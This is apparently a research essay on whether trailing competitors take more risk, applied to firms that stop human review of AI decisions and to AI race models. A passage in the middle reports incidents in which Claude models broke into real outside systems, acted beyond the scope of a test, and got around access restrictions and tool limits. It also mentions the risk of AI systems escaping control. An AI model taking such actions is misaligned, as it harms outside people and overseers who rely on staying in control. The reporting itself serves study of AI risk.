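People who are behind also gamble more in the laboratory. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), for instance, participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those ahead. They may have worked out that it improved their chances, but psychologists have other explanations for how people behave when things are going badly.

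In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Kahneman and Tversky argued that people judge results as gains or losses relative to a reference point and tend to take risks when facing losses. Nishihata and Otani use a later version of the theory, in which a result x is worth (x − r)^α above the reference point r and −λ(r − x)^α below it. Because α is at most 1, each further unit of loss hurts no more than the one before. Because λ is greater than 1, losses hurt more than equal gains please. If α is one half, being six units behind feels only 1.4 times as bad as being three behind. A laggard three units behind would then prefer an even chance of drawing level or falling six behind to staying three behind, even with no prize for winning.

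*Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (Staw, Sandelands and Dutton, 1981) argues that people and organisations under threat consider less information, fall back on familiar routines and concentrate control at the top. A firm that reacted this way would gamble less, not more, when it fell behind, and its executives might take back control of decisions instead of handing them to an AI system.

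The rise and fall in the weightlifters' risk-taking fits more than one of these explanations. A calculating athlete in 20th place is cautious because no lift will bring a medal. Under prospect theory, a gamble also becomes less attractive the further behind someone is. For someone 30 units behind, an even chance of gaining or losing three units feels almost the same as staying put. Threat could also have made the lowest-ranked athletes cautious. Experiments that changed one factor at a time would give better evidence.

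One way to test whether people gamble for the prize or for rank itself is to stop rewarding rank while still showing people where they stand. Those who gamble only for the prize should then stop. Brookins and colleagues report that in a laboratory investment task by Dijk, Holmen and Kirchler, people who were behind preferred bets with a small chance of a large gain, while people who were ahead preferred bets with a likely small gain and a small chance of a large loss. This happened whether or not they were competing for pay, which suggests they cared about rank for its own sake. But in Brookins and colleagues' own card experiment, people's position made some difference to their choices when pay depended on rank, and none when it did not.

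Evidence from outside the laboratory also suggests that people care about rank itself. The bench-press competitions were amateur events with no prize money, yet lifters added about 0.4 kg to their own attempt for each extra kilogram they expected the rival above to attempt. They added 0.1 kg or less for each extra kilogram that the rival below announced. Some of this is necessity, because passing a stronger rival takes a heavier lift. The University of Maryland's Smith School of Business (2015) describes a study of fund managers who were especially likely to make risky changes after being outperformed by colleagues who were close to them in age or had attended the same college. A shared college has no obvious bearing on the prize, so wounded pride seems a likelier explanation than calculation.

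Eriksen and Kvaløy ran a tournament in which the best strategy was to take no risk. According to Brookins and colleagues, people took risks anyway, and took more of them when they had more rivals or had seen how much the previous winner earned. Strategic calculation cannot explain this behavior, and prospect theory does not fully explain risk-taking in competition either. In an experiment by Linde and Sonnemans, which Brookins and colleagues also review, people took more risk when they were sure to earn at least as much as a peer. Prospect theory implies the opposite if the peer's earnings are the reference point.

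The biathlon results fit better with the idea that athletes calculate their risks. Athletes who described themselves in a survey as more willing to take risks generally skied faster before the last shooting round, but they reacted no more strongly to nearby rivals than other athletes did. A general taste for risk therefore does not explain the reaction, though a dislike of being behind still could.

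To distinguish rigidity from a sensible decision to give up, we need to look at a competitor that will certainly fail if it plays safe but might survive if it gambles. Prospect theory and rational calculation both imply that it would gamble, whereas threat rigidity implies that it would stick to its routines. The weightlifters at the bottom of the ranking don't provide this test, because neither a cautious lift nor a bold one would have won them a medal. A firm about to run out of money is a much better test.

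## When handing decisions to AI, or checking them less, is a gamble

Whether delegation is a gamble depends on how it changes a competitor's results. It can raise or lower their average and widen or narrow their spread. In particular, it can make the worst results worse. If competitors use similar AI, their results may also rise and fall together, and a wider spread then helps a laggard less.

### What happens when the reviews stop

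Suppose a competitor's AI system makes 10 decisions a month when staff check every one, and 0.2% of them fail. Without checks, it makes 20 a month, but 2% fail. Each decision brings in 1 and each failure costs 40, much as one bad loan can wipe out the profit on forty good ones. With n decisions a month and a failure rate of f, the average monthly result is n × (1 − 40f).

| | Decisions | Failure rate | Average result | Result if nothing fails | Chance that nothing fails |
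|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With review | 10 | 0.2% | 9.2 | 10 | 98% |
| Without review | 20 | 2% | 4.0 | 20 | 67% |
| Without review, better AI | 20 | 0.2% | 18.4 | 20 | 96% |

Stopping the reviews cuts the average by more than half. But a trailing competitor that must beat 15 to win has no chance with review, because even ten flawless decisions bring in only 10. Without review, it reaches 20 in 67% of months. In the other months it ends at −20 or lower, which is no worse for it than any other loss if only the winner gets paid. This gamble resembles rushing in the speed-and-mistakes model of Gürtler and colleagues, except that here the average falls.

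A laggard with no other way to win would accept a much worse failure rate. If 10% of unreviewed decisions failed, the laggard would lose an average of 60 a month but still get past 15 about 12% of the time. A competitor that had to beat only 9 would be worse off making the same bet, since its chance of doing so would drop from 98% to 67%.

The last row of the table changes only the failure rate of unreviewed decisions. If that rate is just 0.2%, stopping the reviews doubles the average, from 9.2 to 18.4. Leaders and unranked firms want that gain as much as laggards do, so being behind is no longer a special reason to stop checking.

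In general, let n be the number of decisions, f the failure rate and L the cost of a failure, with r for reviewed and u for unreviewed. Stopping the reviews is a gamble in the narrow sense when

nᵤ(1 − fᵤL) ≤ nᵣ(1 − fᵣL).

Otherwise it is an investment. With the numbers above, the two sides are equal when 1.35% of unreviewed decisions fail. The gamble also has to make a win possible, so the laggard must need a result that it can achieve without review but not with it.

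### If the leader stops reviewing too

The 67% applies if the leader keeps reviewing its decisions. Suppose the target of 15 comes from a leader that starts the month 5 ahead and makes the same 10 reviewed decisions. That leader could also stop reviewing. The next table gives the laggard's chance of winning in each case, assuming the two competitors' failures are independent.

| | Laggard reviews | Laggard stops reviewing |
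|---|---|---|
| Leader reviews | 2% | 67% |
| Leader stops reviewing | 33% | 24% |

If both stop reviewing, the head start counts again and the laggard's chance falls to 24%. The laggard would then do better to resume its reviews and wait for the leader to make a mistake. But once the laggard is reviewing, the leader does better to review too. As with the two funds choosing between shares and cash, each is worse off if its rival can predict its choice. If both choose at the same time and care only about winning, the leader does best to drop its reviews about 88% of the time and the laggard about 41%.

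A leader that can copy the laggard's gamble may check its AI less often than the laggard does. If the leader has to keep reviewing, for instance because its customers or a regulator insist on human approval, the usual prediction holds again and the laggard should always stop reviewing.

### How often unreviewed AI fails

The example depends on a failure rate that I have so far simply assumed.

The closest measurement comes from document editing. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 AI models on real documents from 52 professional fields. Each model was asked to make an edit and then reverse it, such as splitting an accounting ledger by type of expense and then merging it again. A perfect model would return the original. After ten of these round trips, with no corrections in between, the best three models had lost or garbled an average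 of 25% of the content.

About 80% of the damage came from what Laban and colleagues call critical failures, which are round trips that lower the document's score by at least 10 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model they tested, got through all ten round trips without one in 62% of runs, close to the 67% in the example. Claude 4.6 Opus did so in half of its runs and GPT 5.4 in 45%. Most steps were nearly perfect, so a firm that checked only a few could easily have concluded that checking was a waste of time.

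The failure rate varies widely between fields and is falling fast. In Python programming, 17 of the 19 models kept the files intact, but the models did much worse with earnings statements and music notation. Among OpenAI's models, the average score after ten round trips rose from 14.7% to 71.5% in 16 months, and the developers have since released stronger ones. Keeping a file intact is only part of good programming, but the contrast suggests that a decision to stop checking the AI's work could be an investment for a software firm and a gamble for an accounting firm.

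AI models can become more accurate on average without becoming more consistent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models dating from early 2024 to mid-2026. They ran each model five times on each of a set of tasks, which included web research and customer service. A model that succeeds at a task with probability p has a consistency score of (2p − 1)², so a model that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds four times in five scores only 0.36. Consistency stayed low throughout, and overall reliability improved only a little over two years while accuracy rose substantially. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they had more ways of solving a problem.

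The most recent models did break fewer rules, and severe violations were rare. Incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common kind.

The example also assumes that an AI system's failure rate stays the same however many decisions it makes in a row. In 23,392 test runs, *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that reliability fell more than proportionally as tasks became longer and more complex. If the failure rate were 4% instead of 2% during a long unreviewed run, the laggard's chance of a clean month would drop from 67% to 44%.

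Some of these failures are easier to anticipate than others. In an older test cited by *Beyond pass@1*, GPT-4o solved 61% of retail tasks on the first attempt and 25% on all eight attempts. If its failures had been spread at random, it would have solved only about 2% all eight times. Most failures therefore fell on particular tasks, which a reviewer could learn to look out for. The rest were closer to bad luck. According to *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), agents that can do a task sometimes drift away from the sequence of steps that successful runs share. Software could detect this drift and intervene without a person reading everything.

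### What review costs

Reviewing AI's work takes up a large share of the time it saves. In Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues' *GDPval* (2025), experienced professionals in 44 occupations set tasks from their own work and judged the results. On the 220 tasks used for the time estimates, an expert needed 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to assess an AI model's version. GPT-5 produced its versions 90 times as fast as an expert, but the speedup fell to 1.12 times once the estimate included the expert's time to review each version and redo any that fell short. Letting the model try repeatedly raised the speedup to 1.39 times.

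Better models can only partly fix this, because the expert would still spend 109 minutes checking each version even if every one passed. That limits the gain to about 3.7 times. A firm that stops checking does not face that limit, so the doubling of output in the example looks modest.

Stopping review can raise a firm's average return if it increases output enough. In the example, an unreviewed decision brings in 0.2 on average. If stopping review let the firm make more than 46 decisions instead of 20, its average total would exceed the 9.2 it gets with review, and every firm would want to stop. Few firms have that many more worthwhile decisions to make, though. And if each unreviewed decision loses money on average, making more of them adds to the loss.

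GDPval also gives a rough idea of how often the worst failures occur. Other experts reviewed the tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to the human professional and rated about 3% of these failures as catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. That is at most about 1.8% of all tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues note that their estimates of time and money saved leave out the cost of such mistakes.

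Firms can check some of an AI's decisions rather than all or none. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. A system that reliably signals when it is unsure lets its owner save time without giving up much protection. In Rabanser and colleagues' tests, recent models had become better at estimating their overall success rate, but not consistently better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

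Most users have kept people involved so far. In a study of 86 deployed systems, which *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

### What review catches

Review in the example cuts failures to a tenth, and few human reviewers may be that good. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, had an AI system carry out 280 social science projects from the research question to the draft paper. When no human checked the work and the AI wrote its own code for the data analysis, 72% of the projects had a critical failure, such as an invented reference or an unsupported causal claim. When a researcher had to approve the work at three points and the analysis used fixed code, 16% had a critical failure.

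A smaller comparison within the study tested the two safeguards separately. Removing only the human approvals raised the failure rate from 20% to 35%, and removing only the fixed code raised it to 45%. With 20 projects in each group, the first difference is seven failures against four, which could easily be chance. Zhu and colleagues also counted a project as a success if the researcher refused to publish it, so some of the improvement came from producing fewer papers, which a trailing competitor would be reluctant to do.

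A firm gives up less by stopping review when its reviewers catch few failures. If the reviewers in the example cut failures only from 2% to 1.5%, the average with review would be 4.0, the same as without it. A firm could then stop reviewing without lowering its average, and a trailing firm would gain a chance of winning. How much of a gamble it is to stop therefore depends on the quality of the reviewers as well as on the AI.

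AI can also make human review faster and more accurate, which weakens the case for dropping it. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool for people who check whether a creditor has met the legal requirements for winning a debt case that the debtor has not contested. With the tool, reviewers were 6% more accurate and took over 25% less time. On one requirement, the balance owed, they made 62% fewer errors.

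AI might do the checking alone. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and together they caught 93. If an AI checker stopped 71% of the failures in the example without slowing anything down, the failure rate would fall from 2% to 0.58% and the average would rise to 15.4, compared with 9.2 under human review. A checker that stopped only 30% would leave the average at 8.8, so relying on it would still be a gamble.

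Those figures probably overstate how well AI checkers perform. Litvak did not count false alarms, which take up time, and the seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. A checker may also miss the same errors as the system it checks. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that AI models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

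### Rare failures and what a firm can learn from them

A firm may not know whether it is gambling. If unreviewed decisions fail 2% of the time, it has a 67% chance of seeing no failure in its first month without review, and might conclude that the checks were unnecessary. It would need about 150 decisions without a failure before a 2% rate became implausible. Without reviewers, it may also take longer to notice failures.

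How often more serious failures occur depends heavily on the setting. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records of its models at work and found no other case as severe. Its first search, of about 141,000 records, had found only three of the four cases because it missed some tests with internet access.

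The rate was far higher in one set of tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. Neither this rate nor the four cases in 481 million records is a good guide to ordinary business use, but they suggest that an AI system's worst results depend heavily on its access and safeguards.

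A busy firm might more easily overlook milder failures. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token, or used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its browsing tool. Anthropic reports minimal real-world impact. Most of these actions bypassed an obstacle, so a trailing firm in a hurry might welcome them until one did real damage.

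### When rivals use the same AI

The calculations so far treat the two competitors' luck as independent. Their results may instead have a correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they move in step. The variance of the difference between them is then

σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂.

If the leader's average result is 1 higher than the laggard's and both have a standard deviation of 1, the laggard wins 24% of the time when the results are independent. At a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the difference falls from 2 to 0.4 and the laggard wins about 6% of the time. When the laggard has a good month, the leader usually has one too, so the gap remains.

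A laggard that uses the leader's AI in the leader's way may therefore lose its chance to overtake. In the review example, suppose both competitors stop reviewing and their systems fail on exactly the same decisions. The leader keeps its head start of 5 in every case, and the laggard's chance falls from 24% to zero.

A laggard can recover some of its chance of winning by using the AI differently from the leader. If it raises its standard deviation to 3 while the leader's stays at 1, it wins 33% of the time even at a correlation of 0.8, compared with 38% if the results are independent. A laggard could also gain by choosing a worse system whose results are independent of the leader's. With both standard deviations at 1 and a starting correlation of 0.8, the switch would raise its chance of winning as long as its average fell by less than 1.24 units.

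Different companies' models tend to make the same mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, against the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro gives as typical of human forecasters. The laggard in the calculation wins 7% of the time at a correlation of 0.77 and 21% at 0.2. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had been guessing. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

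These measures may overstate how much the models have in common. Spiro's errors are the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that models can also agree more than chance would suggest because they all get the hard questions wrong. The reason makes little difference to a laggard, though, because if both firms' systems fail on the same hard cases, their results still move together. A bigger limitation is that correlated answers to test questions need not mean correlated profits. Correlation in profits is easier to check for investment funds, whose returns can be compared directly.

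Competition can also give firms a reason to differ from one another. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, models producers who earn less from an output when others produce the same one, as in the word game Scattergories, where only unique answers score. The model assumes that people who use the same AI get similar answers however they phrase the request. In this model, stronger competition leads to more varied output, and a system that performs worse without competitors can still win users because its answers are different. Raghavan's experiments with language models playing the game supported these predictions.

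This fits open-ended work better than questions with one right answer. Several names for a new product may be equally good, so switching to another AI can set a firm apart, whereas accurate models tend to give the same answer to a test question. A single AI system may still offer limited variety in open-ended work. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that no single model came close to the variety of people's product ideas, although nearly all the newer models it tested produced more variety than the March 2023 version of GPT-4. Turning up a model's randomness setting helped a little, but beyond a certain point the ideas became nonsense.

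### Reliable AI and the leader

AI that only makes a laggard's results more consistent lowers the laggard's chance of winning. Suppose the laggard trails by 1 unit on average and both competitors' results have a standard deviation of 1. If AI halves the laggard's standard deviation to 0.5 without changing its average, its chance falls from 24% to 19%. The AI would have to raise the laggard's average by about 0.2 units to restore the original odds.

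A leader reacts the opposite way, since consistent results protect its lead. It could use more AI while taking less risk by keeping its human reviewers and adding an AI checker. If the checker caught 71% of the failures that the reviewers missed, the chance of any failure in ten decisions would fall from 2% to about 0.6%.

Some evidence suggests that AI already narrows the range of results in this way. Zhu and colleagues cite a comparison in which language models' answers to creative tasks clustered more tightly than people's, while people produced more of the very best answers. A leader that needs steady, competent work would benefit from using AI, while a laggard that needs something exceptional would do better to rely on its staff.

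How much AI a firm uses is therefore a poor sign of whether it is gambling. A trailing firm that uses AI for a few decisions and checks none of them may be gambling more than a leader that uses AI for every decision and has people check each one.

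## Who pays when the gamble fails

A firm that stops reviewing its AI's decisions will have some very bad months, and how much it cares depends on how much of the loss it bears. Bankruptcy limits what a company's owners can lose, and dismissal does much the same for a manager or a politician. A trader who has already missed this year's bonus target has no bonus left to lose in a disastrous December.

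Suppose a company owes 100 but owns assets worth only 90. If it takes no risk, its creditors collect 90 and its owners get nothing. It could instead take on a project with a 20% chance of raising the assets to 150 and an 80% chance of cutting them to 60. The project lowers the average value of the assets from 90 to 78. But if it succeeds, the company repays the debt and the owners keep 50, so the project is worth 10 to them on average. The average amount the creditors collect falls from 90 to 68.

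Economists call this gambling for resurrection. The company in the example has no rival and gambles only because it is close to ruin. A rich company can trail its competitors for years without coming near bankruptcy, and an industry leader can be deep in debt, so a company's rank is a poor guide to how much it still has to lose.

### Banks with little left to lose

Deposit insurance makes the problem worse for banks, because insured depositors have little reason to leave a reckless one. American savings and loan associations took deposits and lent the money as mortgages. In the early 1980s, interest rates rose far above what their old mortgages paid. According to the FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the US deposit insurer, 415 of them were insolvent at the end of 1982. Closing them would have cost about $25 billion, but their own insurance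 fund held $6.3 billion.

Regulators kept many insolvent savings and loan associations open in the hope that interest rates would fall. They had also cut the required capital from 5% of insured deposits to 3%. Under the new rules, the owners of a new association could turn $2 million of their own money into $1.3 billion of assets within a year. The clean-up eventually cost about $160 billion. Gambling alone does not explain that cost, since supervision was weak and the number of insolvent associations grew to 705 by 1985.

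Evidence in *How Important Is Moral Hazard For Distressed Banks?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2020) contradicts many economists' expectation that troubled banks in general behave this way. *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* (2019), by the same researchers, quotes a paper that calls such gambling typical of banks in distress. The 2020 paper covers US banks in 1985–1994 and 2005–2014, and counts a bank as distressed when it ranked in the worst tenth both for capital and for a measure of how close it was to default.

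Outside crises, distressed banks raised their capital by about 0.8 percentage points of assets over the following year, and during crises they raised it by less. They also closed branches, cut dividends and lent less to their own executives, and their earnings became steadier. Even the banks that later failed had been shrinking, but losses used up their capital faster than they could shrink.

Ben-David and colleagues point to several things that could keep a struggling bank from gambling, including a valuable banking licence, managers' own interests and supervision. A 1991 law told US supervisors to step in before a bank's capital ran out. Some banks may still have gambled, because the result is an average and a bank can take risks that do not appear in its accounts. An AI developer in financial trouble has no supervisor with the power to close it, and outsiders would struggle to see whether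 its staff had stopped checking an AI system's work. The banks' restraint is therefore only a weak reason to expect a struggling AI firm to hold back.

### Leaders who would lose office

In war, the person who decides to gamble seldom suffers most of the harm. In *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, Downs and Rocke (1994) start from the fact that citizens know less than their leader about whether a war is worth fighting. Citizens can judge only the result, so they deter reckless wars by removing leaders who lose. This gives a losing leader a reason to continue a war that well-informed citizens would end, because the leader would be removed for accepting peace on bad terms.

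Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, show that the same thing can happen when citizens know everything. The difficulty in their model is that citizens cannot promise to keep a leader who has lost. If n people decide the leader's fate and each supports the leader with probability s, the leader stays in office with a probability of about

Φ(√n · (s − ½)).

Suppose 200 people decide whether a leader stays in office, based on the share of the disputed stakes the country wins. A leader heading for 40% of the stakes has an 8% chance of staying. An even gamble between 20% and 60% gives the country the same share on average but raises the leader's chance to 46%. A similar gamble would lower the chances of a leader heading for 60%, who would want to avoid the risk.

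Goemans and Fey's historical case is Germany's decision of 9 January 1917 to let submarines attack ships without restriction. German leaders were pessimistic about the war and knew this would probably bring in the United States. They were also unwilling to offer workers political reform, so they believed only the spoils of a good peace would keep them in power. British leaders could offer wider voting rights instead and expected to win eventually. They knew Germany might take this gamble, yet still offered terms it could not accept. Goemans and Fey use the case to show that the mechanism can operate, but one well-chosen war cannot show how common it is.

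Both models suggest that it matters who inside a trailing organisation makes the decision. A chief executive who expects to be fired if the next product fails has more reason to skip safety checks than the shareholders do, even if the company is rich.

### Losses that fall on outsiders

A firm can also escape part of a loss when the damage falls on somebody else, which changes the behaviour of leaders as well as laggards. In the earlier review example, a firm that bears all its losses averages 9.2 a month with review and 4.0 without, so only a firm that needs a lucky month would stop reviewing.

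If customers or bystanders bear half of the damage, the firm's own average is 9.6 with review and 12 without it, so every firm gains by stopping review, whatever its position. The same is true whenever the firm bears less than about two-thirds of the damage. Passing costs on to others therefore weakens review across an industry, while a limit on a firm's own losses weakens it mainly at firms close to that limit.

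A competitor that causes a shared disaster suffers from it too, unlike one that harms only others. As the US military rushed from biplanes to jets around the Second World War, accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people, a loss that fell on the country taking the risk. An accidental nuclear war would harm everybody. If a competitor's own loss would be equally bad in either case, both risks should deter it equally.

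A competitor benefits when its rival's mistake hurts only the rival, but it is ruined too when the mistake causes a shared disaster. A state that fears a reckless opponent therefore has an extra reason to win quickly, before the opponent can do something dangerous.

A contest that rewarded only rank would not discourage shared disasters, since a loss that hit both sides equally would leave their order unchanged. Models of AI races therefore need to specify how bad a disaster is compared with losing. Tan's *The Suicide Region* makes a related change to investment theory, which normally predicts that firms will wait when a project is very uncertain. In the standard theory, a failed investor loses only the money already spent. Tan allows for much larger losses in a race towards artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks), and asks why the United States and China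 would speed up anyway.

### A laggard that can win only by cutting corners

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) has the model that deals most directly with laggards. Two states race to use a powerful new technology first. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which both can see, and a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period.

Each state also decides in every period whether to deploy the technology or wait. If it deploys, it can choose the strongest version its knowledge allows or a weaker one it understands better. The stronger version is more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster. At level 3 a state understands the technology fully, so it wins without risk of disaster unless its rival also reaches level 3 and wins first.

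The stronger, riskier version of a technology can differ from the safer one in how people use it as well as in how they build it. President Eisenhower allowed American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, so that they could respond even if they lost contact with Washington. He knew that this raised the risk of a mistake further down the chain of command. An AI system that acts without human approval would likewise be stronger and riskier than one that has to wait for approval.

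The winning state gets 0, and both get −1 if either causes a disaster. The loser gets −e, where e is enmity, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how bad the other side's victory would be. At an enmity of 0.3, defeat is 30% as bad as disaster. As enmity approaches 1, a losing state has almost nothing more to lose from a disaster, much like the owners of an insolvent company.

A simplified version shows when a laggard will gamble. Suppose it is certain to lose if it waits, which costs it e. If it deploys, it causes a disaster with probability d and ends the race one way or the other, by winning or by causing a disaster, with probability p. Otherwise it still loses. Its expected loss is d + (1 − p)e, which is smaller than e when

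e × p > d.

If its technology ends the race half the time, the laggard accepts a disaster risk of up to 15% when enmity is 0.3 and up to 30% when enmity is 0.6. But if it is so far behind that its technology ends the race only 10% of the time, it rejects even a 10% risk at any enmity below 1. A laggard therefore cuts corners only when it hates losing enough and its technology is good enough to win.

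Stafford and colleagues find the same pattern in the full model. Where enmity is high and the laggard is capable, the race becomes safer if the laggard catches up, because a state that has moved from level 1 to level 2 can use a version as capable as its old one at much lower risk. Where enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, the laggard waits while it is behind and starts deploying once it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous than an uneven one.

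These results also hold in versions of the model with more than two states, and in one where a failure harms only the state that caused it. They fit the choices of lagging participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, though people in a laboratory game are a limited guide to how governments behave.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable, which illustrates what high enmity could mean in practice. In the simplified model with p at one half, accepting a 20% risk requires an enmity above 0.4.

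### How safer technology can invite more risk

In one numerical example, Stafford and colleagues start the race with one state at knowledge level 2 and the other at level 1, and set enmity at 0.3. A level-1 version ends the race half the time and a level-2 version 95% of the time, unless the state has reached level 3. A state that uses a version one level below its knowledge runs a 5% risk of disaster. They then vary the risk of disaster from using the strongest version available.

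If that risk is below about 17%, both states always deploy their strongest version. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard waits and the leader uses a safer version, though both would use their strongest one if the laggard caught up. Above 20%, the leader waits too, because it expects that both would use a safer version if the laggard caught up, rather than enter a reckless contest.

The last column of the table follows from these settings, with each state having a 25% chance of moving up a level each period.

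| Disaster risk of one full-strength deployment | Leader | Laggard | If the laggard catches up | Overall chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | Waits | Waits | Both use a safer version | 4% |
| 19% | Uses a safer version | Waits | Both use their strongest version | 10% |
| 16% | Uses its strongest version | Uses its strongest version | Both use their strongest version | 17% |
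| 6% | Uses its strongest version | Uses its strongest version | Both use their strongest version | 6% |

Research that lowers the risk of a full-strength deployment from 21% to 16% quadruples the overall danger, because both states start deploying. Even cutting the risk to 6% leaves the race more dangerous than it was at 21%. Economists call this risk compensation. Drivers who feel safer may drive faster, and a state that trusts its technology more may likewise use a more powerful version.

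Once both states are deploying their strongest versions, further safety improvements reduce the danger, as in the fall from 17% to 6%. More hostile states are more likely to have reached this point, because they will deploy even a very risky technology. Safety research is therefore most likely to backfire between states that are only moderately hostile and have so far held back.

The numbers depend on optimistic assumptions. Stafford and colleagues assume that when several patterns of behaviour are possible, the states settle on the safest one, which real rivals may not do. They also assume that both states know the risk. A state that underestimated it could start deploying when the actual risk was well above the 17% threshold.

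### When only the most advanced system is dangerous

A trailing state's choices matter in Stafford and colleagues' model because any state that deploys the technology can cause a disaster. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume instead that the danger depends only on the most advanced system. Two firms choose how fast to develop, from a full pause to a maximum speed of 1, while knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a slower constant speed, g. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of this knowledge, and a disaster ends both firms' profits.

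In the equilibrium where firms show restraint, the follower always develops at full speed until it catches up with the leader. Its systems are no more capable than ones that already exist, so developing quickly adds no danger and raises its profits. The leader decides whether to pause and let the follower catch up. If safety is far behind, the leader may keep racing forever.

Whether restraint lasts depends on how the danger of racing compares with the profits from speed. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the danger, measured as an equivalent constant rate, is lower than this, both race. A firm that slows down alone gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α, and if the danger is higher than that, the firms cannot both keep racing indefinitely.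 Between these two levels, each firm holds back if it expects the other to, and races if it expects the other to race.

In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the two levels are 0.5 and 1, and the danger is 0.9. Both firms would do better with restraint. But if the follower will race whatever happens, the leader earns 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down until the follower catches up, so the leader races too.

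The right model depends on the type of danger. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption fits the risk that a system with new abilities escapes control, since a firm two years behind is unlikely to build the first such system. It also fits discoveries that are dangerous as soon as anyone makes them. In these cases, a policy aimed at trailing firms would mostly miss the danger.

Delegation usually fits Stafford and colleagues' assumption better. An AI adviser that mistakes a military exercise for an attack could start a war even if the other side's systems were more advanced. Criminals can steal a cyberweapon from whichever state guards it worst, and a copy works as well as the original. An old AI model that approves loans without human checks can do more damage than a newer one whose work people review. Ordinary tournament models cover failures that cost only the firm's own money, such as a bad trade.

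In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the follower adds no danger until it passes a capability threshold, after which it is dangerous in its own right. It also builds up safety knowledge at half the leader's rate. A follower that reaches a given level of capability soon after the leader could therefore be more dangerous than the leader was at that level. The slower learning rate is an assumption, and a follower that could copy the leader's published safety methods might learn faster.

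### More rivals and closer rivals

In an older model, a close rival is dangerous even if it never wins. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman give each team a capability and let it choose a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability s. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, winning safely is worth 1, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − e.

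Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and both teams choose safety level s. The laggard then loses and gets s(1 − e) on average, where e is enmity. It could overtake the leader by cutting its safety to just below s − Δ, and it gains from doing so if s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e. The leader therefore cannot choose a safety level above Δ/e without tempting the laggard to overtake it. If e is 0.5 and Δ is 0.3, both teams settle at a safety level of 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. If Δ shrinks to 0.1, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

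In this model, the leader gambles because the laggard would otherwise gamble. A leading hockey team, by contrast, defends when its rival pulls the goalkeeper. The leader acts differently in the model because extra risk always makes a team faster, so it protects a lead as well as closing a gap.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that races are usually more dangerous when a small advantage in performance makes victory much more likely. In their model, information has mixed effects because states that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically.

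The number of competitors can affect the risk of disaster even when nobody is behind. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger share into speed, so a disaster becomes more likely. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though the expected value of reaching the goal is negative. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

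That is another kind of capped loss, because a firm that leaves the race still faces the danger. But it applies to every firm, so it cannot explain why laggards would take more risk than leaders.

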